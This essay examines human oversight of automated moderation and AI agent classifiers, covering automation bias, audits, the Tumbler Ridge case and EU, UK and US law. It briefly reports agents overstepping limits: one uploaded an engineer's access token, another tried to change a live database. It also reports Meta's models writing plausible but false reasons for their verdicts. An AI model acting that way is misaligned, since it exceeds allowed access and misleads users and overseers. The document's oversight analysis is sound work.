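Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. It differs from approval fatigue, which comes from the number of requests and could set in even if the person distrusted the machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A moderator who confirms a false flag on the football post makes an error of commission. One who skims a long thread because the software highlighted only one comment, and so misses a threat further down, makes an error of omission.

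The bias has persisted with newer AI tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Moderation software can easily add extra effort, for example by letting reviewers confirm a flag with one click but requiring a written reason to dismiss it.

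An automated suggestion can mislead people even when they have good information about a case or expertise in the subject. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which participants read a defendant's file, with or without a risk score, and decided whether to release the defendant before trial. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparities. In another experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

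These effects vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions, so an operator should measure them among its own reviewers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes an earlier review's method of counting the cases in which a machine's wrong output changed a person's correct first judgement. This requires the person to judge each case before seeing the output. Suppose a moderator decides 1,000 flagged posts without help and gets 900 right. The model's verdict is wrong on 100 of those 900, and after seeing it the moderator changes 30 of those 100 decisions to match. The moderator has then abandoned 30 per cent of the correct decisions that the model contradicted. A full test would also count the mistakes that the moderator corrected after seeing the model's verdict.

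According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, people are also less likely to over-rely on a machine's answer if they decide before seeing it. The procedure that measures the bias is therefore also a partial remedy. It takes more time per case, because the reviewer can no longer start from the model's conclusion and look for reasons to agree. The same research suggests that explanations help when checking them is easier than solving the whole problem. For example, a moderator can quickly check "The threat is in the third reply", but a fluent paragraph on why the post is threatening mostly gives them reasons to agree.

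### Overseeing cases, rules and results

The last premise is that people can oversee a system without deciding every case. People who do this are "on the loop" rather than "in the loop." They set the rules and thresholds, and they check what the system has done. A company may do one of these jobs well and the other hardly at all.

| What people oversee | Information they need | Time | Authority | Which cases to open |
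|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cases | The original item with its context | Enough to read each item | To reverse the model's decision | Hard or serious cases, plus some chosen at random |
| Rules and thresholds | Both error rates at several settings, with examples | A review before each change of policy or model | To change a setting or stop a release | Close calls, and cases the policy doesn't settle |
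| Results | Labelled samples of upheld, dismissed and unflagged items, and reports of harm | Regular audits | To suspend the system or return decisions to people | Random items with a known chance of selection |

Lack of time usually rules out human review of every case. If reviewing each action took 20 seconds in the example with a million actions, people would need about three eight-hour shifts for the 4,826 blocks, 56 for the 81,023 dismissed flags and almost 700 for everything. An operator with a small staff will be tempted to have them review only the blocks. The staff could then release the 3,996 harmless actions that the pipeline had stopped, but they would not see the 170 dangerous ones it had let through.

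According to Anthropic, users can print the default rules of auto mode's classifier with one command and edit them, for example to list the servers that the classifier should trust. Administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. But users who edit a rule don't automatically learn how the edit affects the miss rate. Even Anthropic's engineers, who have test sets to measure this, struggled to improve the classifier's instructions. A user who adds an exception after one annoying block has much less evidence of its effect.

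To track outcomes, Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster, and in another, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. Such a log can include harm that no classifier flagged, if somebody notices and reports it. It can't be used to calculate how often harm occurs, because it leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

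At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one block by auto mode. Users know immediately when a command is blocked and may complain, but they may learn weeks later, or never, that the classifier wrongly allowed one. People who adjust thresholds in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them, even if wrongly allowing a command does more harm. They need the random audits in the table's last row to correct for this.

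### How the second stage decides what people see

Even where an operator keeps human reviewers, the automated second stage largely determines what reaches them. It can dismiss a flag, place it low in the queue or summarise it misleadingly. At Meta, models clear items from the human queue, so reviewers will not open the items that a model confidently misjudges.

The earlier sampling example assumed that 8,000 of the 81,023 dismissed flags were close calls, and that these contained 80 of the 104 dangerous actions. If the operator sent all 8,000 to people before acting, the review would take between five and six shifts. Perfect reviewers would catch all 80, raising the number of dangerous actions stopped from 830 to 910 in 1,000. They would never see the other 90, because the second stage confidently dismissed 24 and the first stage never flagged 66. Reviewers who performed like Anthropic's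 testers would catch only about 11 of the 80.

An operator can test reviewers' attention by mixing known violations into the queue, much as Anthropic's vendor did with its false prompt. It can also keep the queue short enough that people read what is in it. Neither step helps with cases the software has kept out of the queue. To find those, people need to review a random sample of dismissed and unflagged items, reading the full record instead of the model's summary. The sample shows them kinds of violation that the model doesn't mark as doubtful. Without it, reviewers may reasonably conclude from the cases they receive that the model escalates every case it can't judge reliably.

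### The Tumbler Ridge account

In one much-discussed case, software did alert staff to a dangerous user. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

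O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then examined it to determine whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the test was whether there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

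Staff did not all agree. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed the conversations, in which the user described gun violence over several days. Some saw a possible sign of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police.

What happened next is in dispute. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that people present at the shooting filed 30 complaints in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies this. He says that the executive whom the plaintiffs blame had no part in the decision, that the investigators report to Kwon,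 and that public relations played no role.

If OpenAI's version of events is right, the reviewers saw the case and applied a referral rule that was too strict. OpenAI has since changed that rule. O'Leary says the criteria now allow for users who pose a risk without mentioning a target, a method and a time, and that OpenAI would refer the same account today. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers judged the case correctly but lacked the authority to act on it. In either case, reading the conversations more carefully would not have helped, and neither would a more accurate classifier, since the first stage had already flagged the account.

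According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine its criteria several months before she wrote, so the looser rule may have been in force before the shooting. If it was, applying it to accounts that OpenAI had already banned could have brought this account back to a reviewer. For the most serious harms, it may be worth reopening old cases when a threshold changes, though companies usually think about future ones.

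The user also opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users did not detect. The company found the account only after the shooter's name became public. Human reviewers could do nothing about it, because no flag reached them.

The case doesn't show how low the threshold for referring users to the police should have been. The reviewers had to judge this user without knowing what she would do, alongside other people who had written violent things to a chatbot, most of whom were presumably never going to hurt anyone. A lower threshold would have sent more of those people to the police too. A referral also might not have prevented the attack, since the police already knew the user from earlier contacts over her mental health.

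People can also wrongly clear a flag that software got right, which another lawsuit accuses OpenAI's staff of doing. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, an unnamed woman says OpenAI deactivated a man's account after flagging it for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". She alleges that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although the chats named people he was targeting and one was titled "Violence list expansion". He was later arrested and charged with making bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If her account is accurate, the automated flag would have protected people better without the human review.

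In the Tumbler Ridge and stalking cases, OpenAI's staff reviewed the flags under the company's own rules. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining such safety systems are those who profit from them. Outsiders need records to check the decisions. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over documents for an investigation of the Tumbler Ridge case, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company asked a court in October to review the order. OpenAI also fought to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed. On 3 December, a California judge ordered it to release most of them on 8 December, except the conversations about weapons and explosives. The logs will let outsiders judge how alarming the conversations were, but they would also need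 OpenAI's internal records of the decision to learn why nobody called the police.

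## When the law requires a person

OpenAI's staff reviewed the flags on those two accounts under the company's own rules. In some cases the law requires an operator to involve a person, usually because the decision seriously affects someone or because the person it affects has complained.

Suppose the man who wrote the football post lives in the EU. A classifier flags "You're dead on Saturday", and a language model that can't see his friend's reply removes the post. He appeals, explaining that he and his friend were about to play a match, and another language model reads the appeal.

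### What the platform has to disclose

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) doesn't require a person to look at a post before the platform removes it. In *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?*, Enarsson (2025) concludes that EU content rules nevertheless in effect require a mix of automation and human oversight. Most of the human oversight in the DSA comes after removal.

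Article 17 requires the platform to send the author a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must identify the rule, the facts it relied on and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether it used automated means to find the post or to decide what to do with it. The author should therefore learn that software did both, but may not learn that there were two stages. In the Commission's public database of these statements, platforms mark each decision as fully, partly or not automated. A removal counts as fully automated whether a detector made it alone or a language model confirmed it.

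If the model had dismissed the flag, the platform would not have owed anyone a statement, because Article 17 covers only restrictions. But if another user had reported the post as illegal, Article 16 would have required the platform to tell that user what it decided and whether it used automated means, and the user could have complained if the post stayed up. Users cannot challenge a dismissal when only the platform's own detector flagged the post.

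Article 15 requires regular public reports on automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms, which Peers (2026) defines as those that 10 per cent of the EU population visit monthly, must also break these indicators down by official EU language. This could help test the complaint by some of Meta's employees that its models do worse outside English. However, Article 15 doesn't require separate figures for each stage. In the 10,000-post example, the second stage confirms 90 per cent of the violations it receives, but the whole pipeline catches only 81 per cent of all violations, so readers need to know which figure a platform is reporting.

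### Whether a model can decide the appeal

Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain for free, and the platform must reverse a decision if the complaint shows that it was unjustified. Under Article 20(6), suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". The rule applies to single posts as well as whole accounts, though small companies are generally exempt.

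Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) defends a loose reading, under which staff supervise the complaint system without reading every case. The argument relies partly on Recital 58, in the Act's preamble, which applies the phrase "subject to human review" to complaint-handling systems, not individual complaints. Under this reading, a second model could decide the football appeal, as long as qualified staff regularly examined samples of its decisions and corrected the system.

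The stricter reading fits Article 20(6) better. That paragraph requires decisions to be made under supervision and bans making them solely by automated means. If supervising the system were enough, the ban would add very little. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it.

| How the platform handles appeals | If supervising the system is enough | If a person must contribute to each decision |
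|---|---|---|
| A model decides and nobody checks its work | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| A model decides, and staff audit samples and correct the system | Probably lawful | Unlawful |
| A model decides clear appeals and staff decide doubtful ones | Probably lawful if staff also supervise the model | Lawful only for appeals that staff decide |
| A model proposes an answer, and a person reads the case and can change it | Lawful | Lawful |

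Even the stricter reading doesn't require a reviewer to start from scratch or spend a fixed time on each case. A reviewer could open the football thread, find the shin pads and reject the model's proposed answer within a minute. Given the evidence on automation bias, a reviewer who only clicks "confirm" adds little beyond formal approval.

Verfassungsblog also objects that reviewing every contested decision is impractical, citing the 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments that YouTube removed in three months. But Article 20 covers only decisions that somebody contests, and users in the EU contested about 165 million across all platforms in two years. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 115,000 eight-hour shifts, or roughly 260 people working full time for those two years. At two minutes each, it would take about 1,600 people. Verfassungsblog puts Facebook's moderation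 workforce at 15,000. The number of people required is therefore not absurd, although they would have to cover every EU language, and a better appeals process would probably attract more appeals.

The Verfassungsblog article's objection about quality is stronger. Overworked reviewers with quotas tend to approve whatever the software decided, and the DSA barely regulates their pay or working conditions. A smaller, better-trained staff examining representative samples might correct more mistakes overall. The article would still let anyone who loses a whole account appeal to a person, with narrow exceptions for cases such as spam.

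### Enforcement under the DSA

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found fault with how Facebook and Instagram let users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026 it accepted commitments from Meta, made them legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

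*Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that users who appeal will get a text box to explain their case and can attach up to three files. The football player could mention the match and attach the fixture list. This gives the reviewer better evidence, but it doesn't determine whether the reviewer is a person. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) quotes Martha Dimitratou of the campaign group Repro Uncensored, who wants Meta to explain who will examine the files and what part automation will play.

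The Commission told Ströbele Romero's outlet, netzpolitik.org, that closing this part of the case was not a finding that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content. The Commission has no open case on Meta's content moderation or complaint handling. In an earlier article, *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reports getting no answer after asking Meta whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals and how an appeal can work if the system that imposed a ban also judges the complaint.

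In March 2026 Meta said that people would play a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. It has made no comparable promise about appeals over individual posts, although Article 20(6) covers those too. Meta may well involve people in those appeals, but its public statements don't establish that.

The Commission's other actions are less directly relevant. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned paid verification badges, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists adequate training and resources for human reviewers among the possible remedies. That case concerns violations that Meta left up, so the DSA can create pressure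 for human review of missed violations as well as wrongful removals. Meta can still reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

National courts have mostly ruled on disclosure. Danny Mekić, a Dutch user with a paid account on X, criticised the Commission in a post in October 2023, and X hid his account from search suggestions. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that the court found breaches of Article 17 and of the duty to provide a contact point for users. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, believes that this was the first ruling on Article 17 and shadowbanning, the practice of making an account less visible without telling the user. A platform therefore can't avoid giving reasons by having its second stage demote a post instead of deleting it.

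Businesses have further protection under the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation. In June 2026, the Danish Competition Council found that Meta had suspended a business user without giving the required reasons and had failed to handle complaints effectively (*The Competition Council rules against Meta*, 2026). It treated Meta's failure to answer repeated requests as a decision for which Meta is accountable.

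A user can also take a dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21 of the DSA, though the body's decision doesn't bind the platform. According to the Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms often fail to send the Centre the disputed content, and it then decides in the user's favour by default, without reviewing the post.

The DSA helps users of chatbots and coding agents much less. Article 20 applies to online platforms, which store material for users and make it available to the public. A private answer that OpenAI's safety reasoner blocks, or a command that Claude Code's classifier stops, isn't material of that kind.

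### When an automated decision affects someone seriously

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any organisation that uses personal data to make decisions about people, whether or not it runs a platform. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

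Adding a second model does not change whether a decision is solely automated. No person is involved in removing the football post, so the remaining question is whether the removal affects the author seriously enough for the law to require a person.

*Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) summarises a Belgian appeal court's June 2024 ruling on this question. Meta had deleted a politician's posts, added warnings to the politician's Facebook page and reduced the page's reach (shadowbanning). For all but one of these sanctions, Meta could not show that a person had intervened. The court held that the deletions and warnings did not have a significant enough effect to fall under Article 22, but that the shadowban did, because a politician depends on reaching people. It accepted that enforcing Facebook's rules could fall under the contract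 exception, but found the shadowban unlawful because no person had taken part and the politician had no way to contest it.

By that reasoning, the person who wrote the football post probably can't rely on Article 22 to contest one deletion. They would have a stronger case if the deletion led to a strike and they lost an account they used for work after several strikes. Article 22 might also cover a ban from an AI service that someone's job depends on.

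The court also held that Meta's privacy policy didn't properly inform users about automated decisions, and that this made the deletions unlawful too, even where the posts broke Facebook's rules. This holding is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment, because the duty to inform mainly concerns decisions that fall under Article 22. The court stressed that its ruling doesn't automatically extend to other cases.

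### When the person at the end doesn't count

An operator might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each ban. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited that option in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision.

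The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could call its score mere preparation, and the bank, which made the decision, usually wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Suppose a classifier rates an account as dangerous, a language model recommends a ban, and an employee follows the recommendation almost every time. By analogy with SCHUFA, the model's recommendation could count as the decision and the employee's click as only its execution. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a platform that runs every stage itself holds all the information and can't pass responsibility for the score to another company. Information and responsibility could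 again be split between companies if a platform bought its verdicts from an outside moderation firm. A high approval rate also wouldn't prove that the employee merely carries out the model's decision, since an employee who carefully checks an accurate model will agree with it most of the time.

A Dutch court had already examined what the employees contributed. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud, and argued that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the human role in these deactivations was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualified the employees to judge the cases, and it had not heard from the drivers before acting.

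Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities similarly require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. A moderator who sees only the summary "user threatens acquaintance with death on a named day" would struggle to meet this standard. To defend its process, an operator would need records of what its reviewers could open, how long they spent and how often they overruled the model, including on test cases where the model was wrong.

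The largest penalty so far for this kind of automation also went to Uber. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 under Articles 22 and 13, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls it the second-largest fine under EU privacy law. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation.

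*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that there was no human review and that Uber has appealed. *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) more cautiously describes the review as inadequate and quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human."

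The word "first" matters for social media platforms because, if the courts agree with Verdier, a company that disables accounts automatically and involves a person only on appeal could be doing so too late, unless it can rely on one of the exceptions. Meta promises that people will play a key role in appeals against disabled accounts, but that promise doesn't cover the original decision to disable them.

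### Access to the pipeline's records

People can also use the GDPR to find out what each stage recorded about them. In a separate case, Mekić asked X for the data behind the restriction. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the court ordered X to explain the factors in its automated decision and to provide information about its reputation scores, labels and "Guano", a system that records moderation actions on an account.

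X invoked trade secrets to withhold large parts of its internal moderation notes, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give extensive access (Digital Policy Alert, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*). Mekić had previously received only about 10 per cent of the data, and X faces a penalty of €4,000 for each day it doesn't comply, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). On 17 April, Kathmann and Dassen asked the Dutch government what the ruling meant for the right of access in the Netherlands and the rest of Europe (*Vragen van de leden Kathmann (GroenLinks-PvdA) en Dassen (Volt)*, 2026).

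The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, that a company that claims information is a trade secret must submit it to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The football player could use the same right of access to request the detector's score and the language model's written reasons. The right to an explanation of the system's logic is narrower, because it applies mainly to decisions covered by Article 22.

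### A proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would state when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for platforms to rely on the contract exception, but users would keep the right to human intervention.

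The rewrite doesn't appear to have taken effect by autumn 2026. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer published in October, still describes Article 22 as a restriction on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The AI Act amendment that came into force in July 2026 was a separate law and did not alter the GDPR.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act contains the EU's most detailed description of human oversight, but it mostly doesn't apply to moderation. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and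 authority.

This does not generally require a person to approve each output. The Act comes closest with remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including some in education, employment, credit and law enforcement. Ordinary content moderation is not on the list, so neither the detector nor the language model in the football example is high-risk merely because it moderates posts. The same model could be high-risk if a company used it to end work relationships, as with Uber's drivers.

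These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The July amendment moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The United Kingdom's codes

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 leaves services more freedom to automate appeals than the DSA does. Section 192, on how services judge whether content is illegal, expressly covers judgements by human moderators, automated systems or both together. Section 21 requires services to have a complaints procedure and take appropriate action on complaints, but it doesn't require a person to decide each one. Users can also complain if a service restricts their content using detection technology in a way its terms don't allow.

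Ofcom, the regulator, sets out the details in codes of practice. A service that follows the recommended measures counts as complying with the related duties, but services can choose other measures if they meet the Act's requirements. The codes on illegal content recommend that moderation teams have adequate resources and training, and that larger or riskier services set targets for the speed and accuracy of their decisions.

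The codes are more specific about hash matching for child sexual abuse material. Human moderators should review an appropriate proportion of the matches, and a service should consider how accurate its technology is and which matches are most likely to be false. This resembles the supervision by sampling that Verfassungsblog favours for the DSA. The codes would apparently allow a British platform to let a second model decide the football appeal, as long as the complaint system as a whole worked properly.

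British data protection law may still give the author a right to human intervention if the decision is serious enough. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with rules that permit significant automated decisions more widely but still tightly restrict those that use sensitive data, such as information on health or religion. People can still obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The new rules define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a token click shouldn't be enough in the UK either.

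### Files that no employee has opened

American federal law generally lets a platform remove the football post and reject the appeal without involving a person. But whether an employee has looked at an item can matter a great deal if the company reports it to the authorities.

Companies that find apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. Many companies find it by hash matching and may send a report without anyone opening the file. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed federal agents to re-examine a package that a delivery company's employees had already opened, on the principle that the agents could repeat the private search but not go beyond it.

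Federal appeal courts disagree about how to apply this principle when software has matched a file but no employee has viewed it.

| Case | Appeal court | Company that found the match | Could police open the file without a warrant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reddick* (2018) | Fifth Circuit | Microsoft | Yes |
| *Miller* (2020) | Sixth Circuit | Google | Yes |
| *Wilson* (2021) | Ninth Circuit | Google | No |
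| *Maher* (2024) | Second Circuit | Google | No, but the evidence remained admissible |

In *Reddick*, the court reasoned that the detective who opened the files only confirmed what the hash match had already indicated. The *Miller* court reasoned similarly. A Google employee had previously viewed an image with the same hash, and the defendant didn't dispute that the matching technology was reliable, so the court considered it virtually certain that the detective would see the same image and learn nothing else important.

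The court in *Wilson* considered it irrelevant that a Google employee had once seen another person's copy of the images. Nobody at Google had opened Wilson's files, and Google's report described them only by a general category. The officer opened them, learned what the images showed, and used that information to obtain warrants. The court threw out the conviction. A California appeal court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same search in Wilson's separate state case.

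In *Maher*, the Second Circuit likewise held that comparing hashes is a different search from looking at a picture, so the police had gone further than Google. But it upheld the conviction because the officers had reasonably believed at the time that their warrantless search was lawful.

The reasoning in *Miller* depends on the accuracy of the hash database. An accurate match makes it nearly certain that two images are the same, but it doesn't show that either is illegal. The Colombian police cartoon, for example, perfectly matched an entry in Meta's bank that was itself wrong.

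A two-stage pipeline that looks for new images raises a harder question than any of these cases. Suppose a classifier flags a photo that is in no database, and a vision model confirms the flag and writes a description. No person has ever viewed a copy, so one of the main reasons behind the argument in *Miller* doesn't apply. Under *Wilson* and *Maher*, the police would probably need a warrant, because a model processing the photo is not the same as a person seeing it. The model's description might help them get one.

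A company could instead have an employee open each file before reporting it. The police could then usually look at the same file without a warrant, but the employee would have to view the material that platforms are trying to keep their moderators from seeing.

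## Who answers for a decision no person made

A law can require a company to involve a person in a decision, but a user who has lost an account also needs to know who answers for that decision. Someone is accountable for a decision if outsiders can identify them, if they have to explain the decision, if the people it affects can challenge them, and if they can correct it. They needn't have made the decision themselves. A newspaper's editor answers for articles that reporters wrote, and a company can answer for what its software does.

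### How two automated stages can get in the way

The explanation a user receives may come from the second model and leave out why the first one flagged the post. Suppose the notice about the football post reads, "Your post threatens a named person with death on a particular day." This gives the language model's conclusion but not the detector's reason for flagging the post. Usually the omission won't matter, because the author should be able to get the post back by refuting the conclusion.

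It matters if the detector singles out one group. Suppose the fans of two clubs write 1,000 equally rough jokes per club. The detector flags 600 by one club's fans, who write in a dialect that was rare in its training data, and 200 by the other's. If the language model confirms half of each, the platform removes 300 posts from one group and 100 from the other. All 400 authors may receive an explanation that fits the rule, but none would learn that the detector flagged one group three times as often.

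The second model can also give false reasons for its decision, as some of Meta's models did when they learned to write plausible reasons for an expected verdict. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) warns that such explanations can prevent users from seeking a proper remedy. An operator can test an explanation by removing the fact it cites and running the post again. If the verdict stays the same, that fact didn't decide the case.

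An appeal has a similar weakness if it goes to a similar model with the same post and instructions, because that model will probably repeat the mistake. Wisniak describes the risk as a "self-perpetuating loop" and would let language models sort appeals but not decide them. The risk is smaller when the appeal contains new information. If the author mentions the football match, even the original model might restore the post, but only if the appeal form lets the author add an explanation.

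Correcting one case may also leave the cause in place, as it did with the Colombian police cartoon.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to tell who is responsible for the result. He called this the "problem of many hands." A two-stage pipeline has the same problem. If the platform wrongly removes the football post, several parties may have contributed.

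| Party | Contribution to the mistake | What the party can change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writer | Wrote a rule on threats with no exception for jokes | The rule |
| Whoever set the threshold | Had the detector flag posts above 0.7, and this one scored 0.8 | The threshold |
| Engineer who prepared the model's input | Left out the friend's reply | The input |
| Model supplier | Built a model that takes banter literally | Later versions of the model |
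| Operator | Let software remove posts with no person involved | Any of the above, if necessary by switching supplier |

Each of the first four can point to the others, and none of them decided to remove this post. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because nobody controls or foresees their behaviour well enough to deserve the blame for it. That may be true of a single mistake, since no engineer could have predicted this exchange about football. But the operator can answer for the mistake even if no individual deserves blame, because it chose to let software remove posts, knew that some removals would be wrong, and can reverse them. Users usually lack a way to find out which part failed and to reach somebody who can fix it.

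Responsibility is harder to assign when the model comes from an outside supplier. Wisniak points out that platforms used to be able to correct their own models, but with a bought-in language model it may be unclear whether the platform or the supplier should fix an error. It is probably most workable for the supplier to answer to the platform for the model, and for the platform to answer to the user for the decision. The user can't see which model the platform runs or change it, but the platform can rewrite the instructions, move the threshold or replace the model, as Meta did when it switched from Gemini to its own Muse Spark.

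Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to the system absorbs the blame and protects the system at their own expense. A moderator who has 20 seconds to confirm a ban could easily end up in this position.

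If an engineer's coding agent deletes branches from a shared server in auto mode, the employer might blame the engineer for not watching, even though Anthropic designed the classifier and the employer allowed the agent to use that server. The engineer may be partly at fault for giving a vague instruction, but can't explain why the classifier allowed the command or prevent it from making the same mistake for someone else.

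The usual reply to both problems is that the operator is still answerable, no matter who wrote the rule or clicked the button. This is right in principle, and the Danish Competition Council took much the same view when it treated Meta's silence as Meta's decision. But this does little to help a user when the operator won't respond.

### Wrongful bans at Meta

In the summer of 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Facebook or Instagram accounts, often for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one.

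The number of complaints doesn't show how often Meta was wrong, since people it banned correctly may complain too. Individual cases are more informative. Instagram suspended Lucia, a 21-year-old in Texas, under the child exploitation policy without telling her which post was at fault. She could only guess that software had mistaken her and an adult friend for children in a photo of them in bikini tops. She appealed, and Meta restored the account without explanation about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with its press office.

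The BBC found that Meta frequently reversed bans after BBC journalists asked about them, though the timing could be a coincidence in any single case. Somebody at Meta evidently had the authority to correct these decisions within hours, but the banned users couldn't reach that person through the ordinary appeal. Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary whose business account Instagram had disabled, said in the CTV News article *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts* that he had been told to expect an answer in one or two days but had heard nothing for about 130.

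A human reviewer doesn't always solve the problem. Instagram banned Ryan, a former teacher in London, in May 2025 under the same policy. He spent a month appealing, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and confirmed the violation. At the end of July Instagram apologised, restored the account and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Ryan lost his Instagram account again and his Facebook account for the first time.

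It isn't clear what caused the second ban. Meta may have corrected its decision about Ryan without correcting whatever had flagged him. Blaming the moderator who confirmed the first ban would explain very little, because Ryan never learned what evidence the moderator had.

### The Oversight Board's first ruling on an account ban

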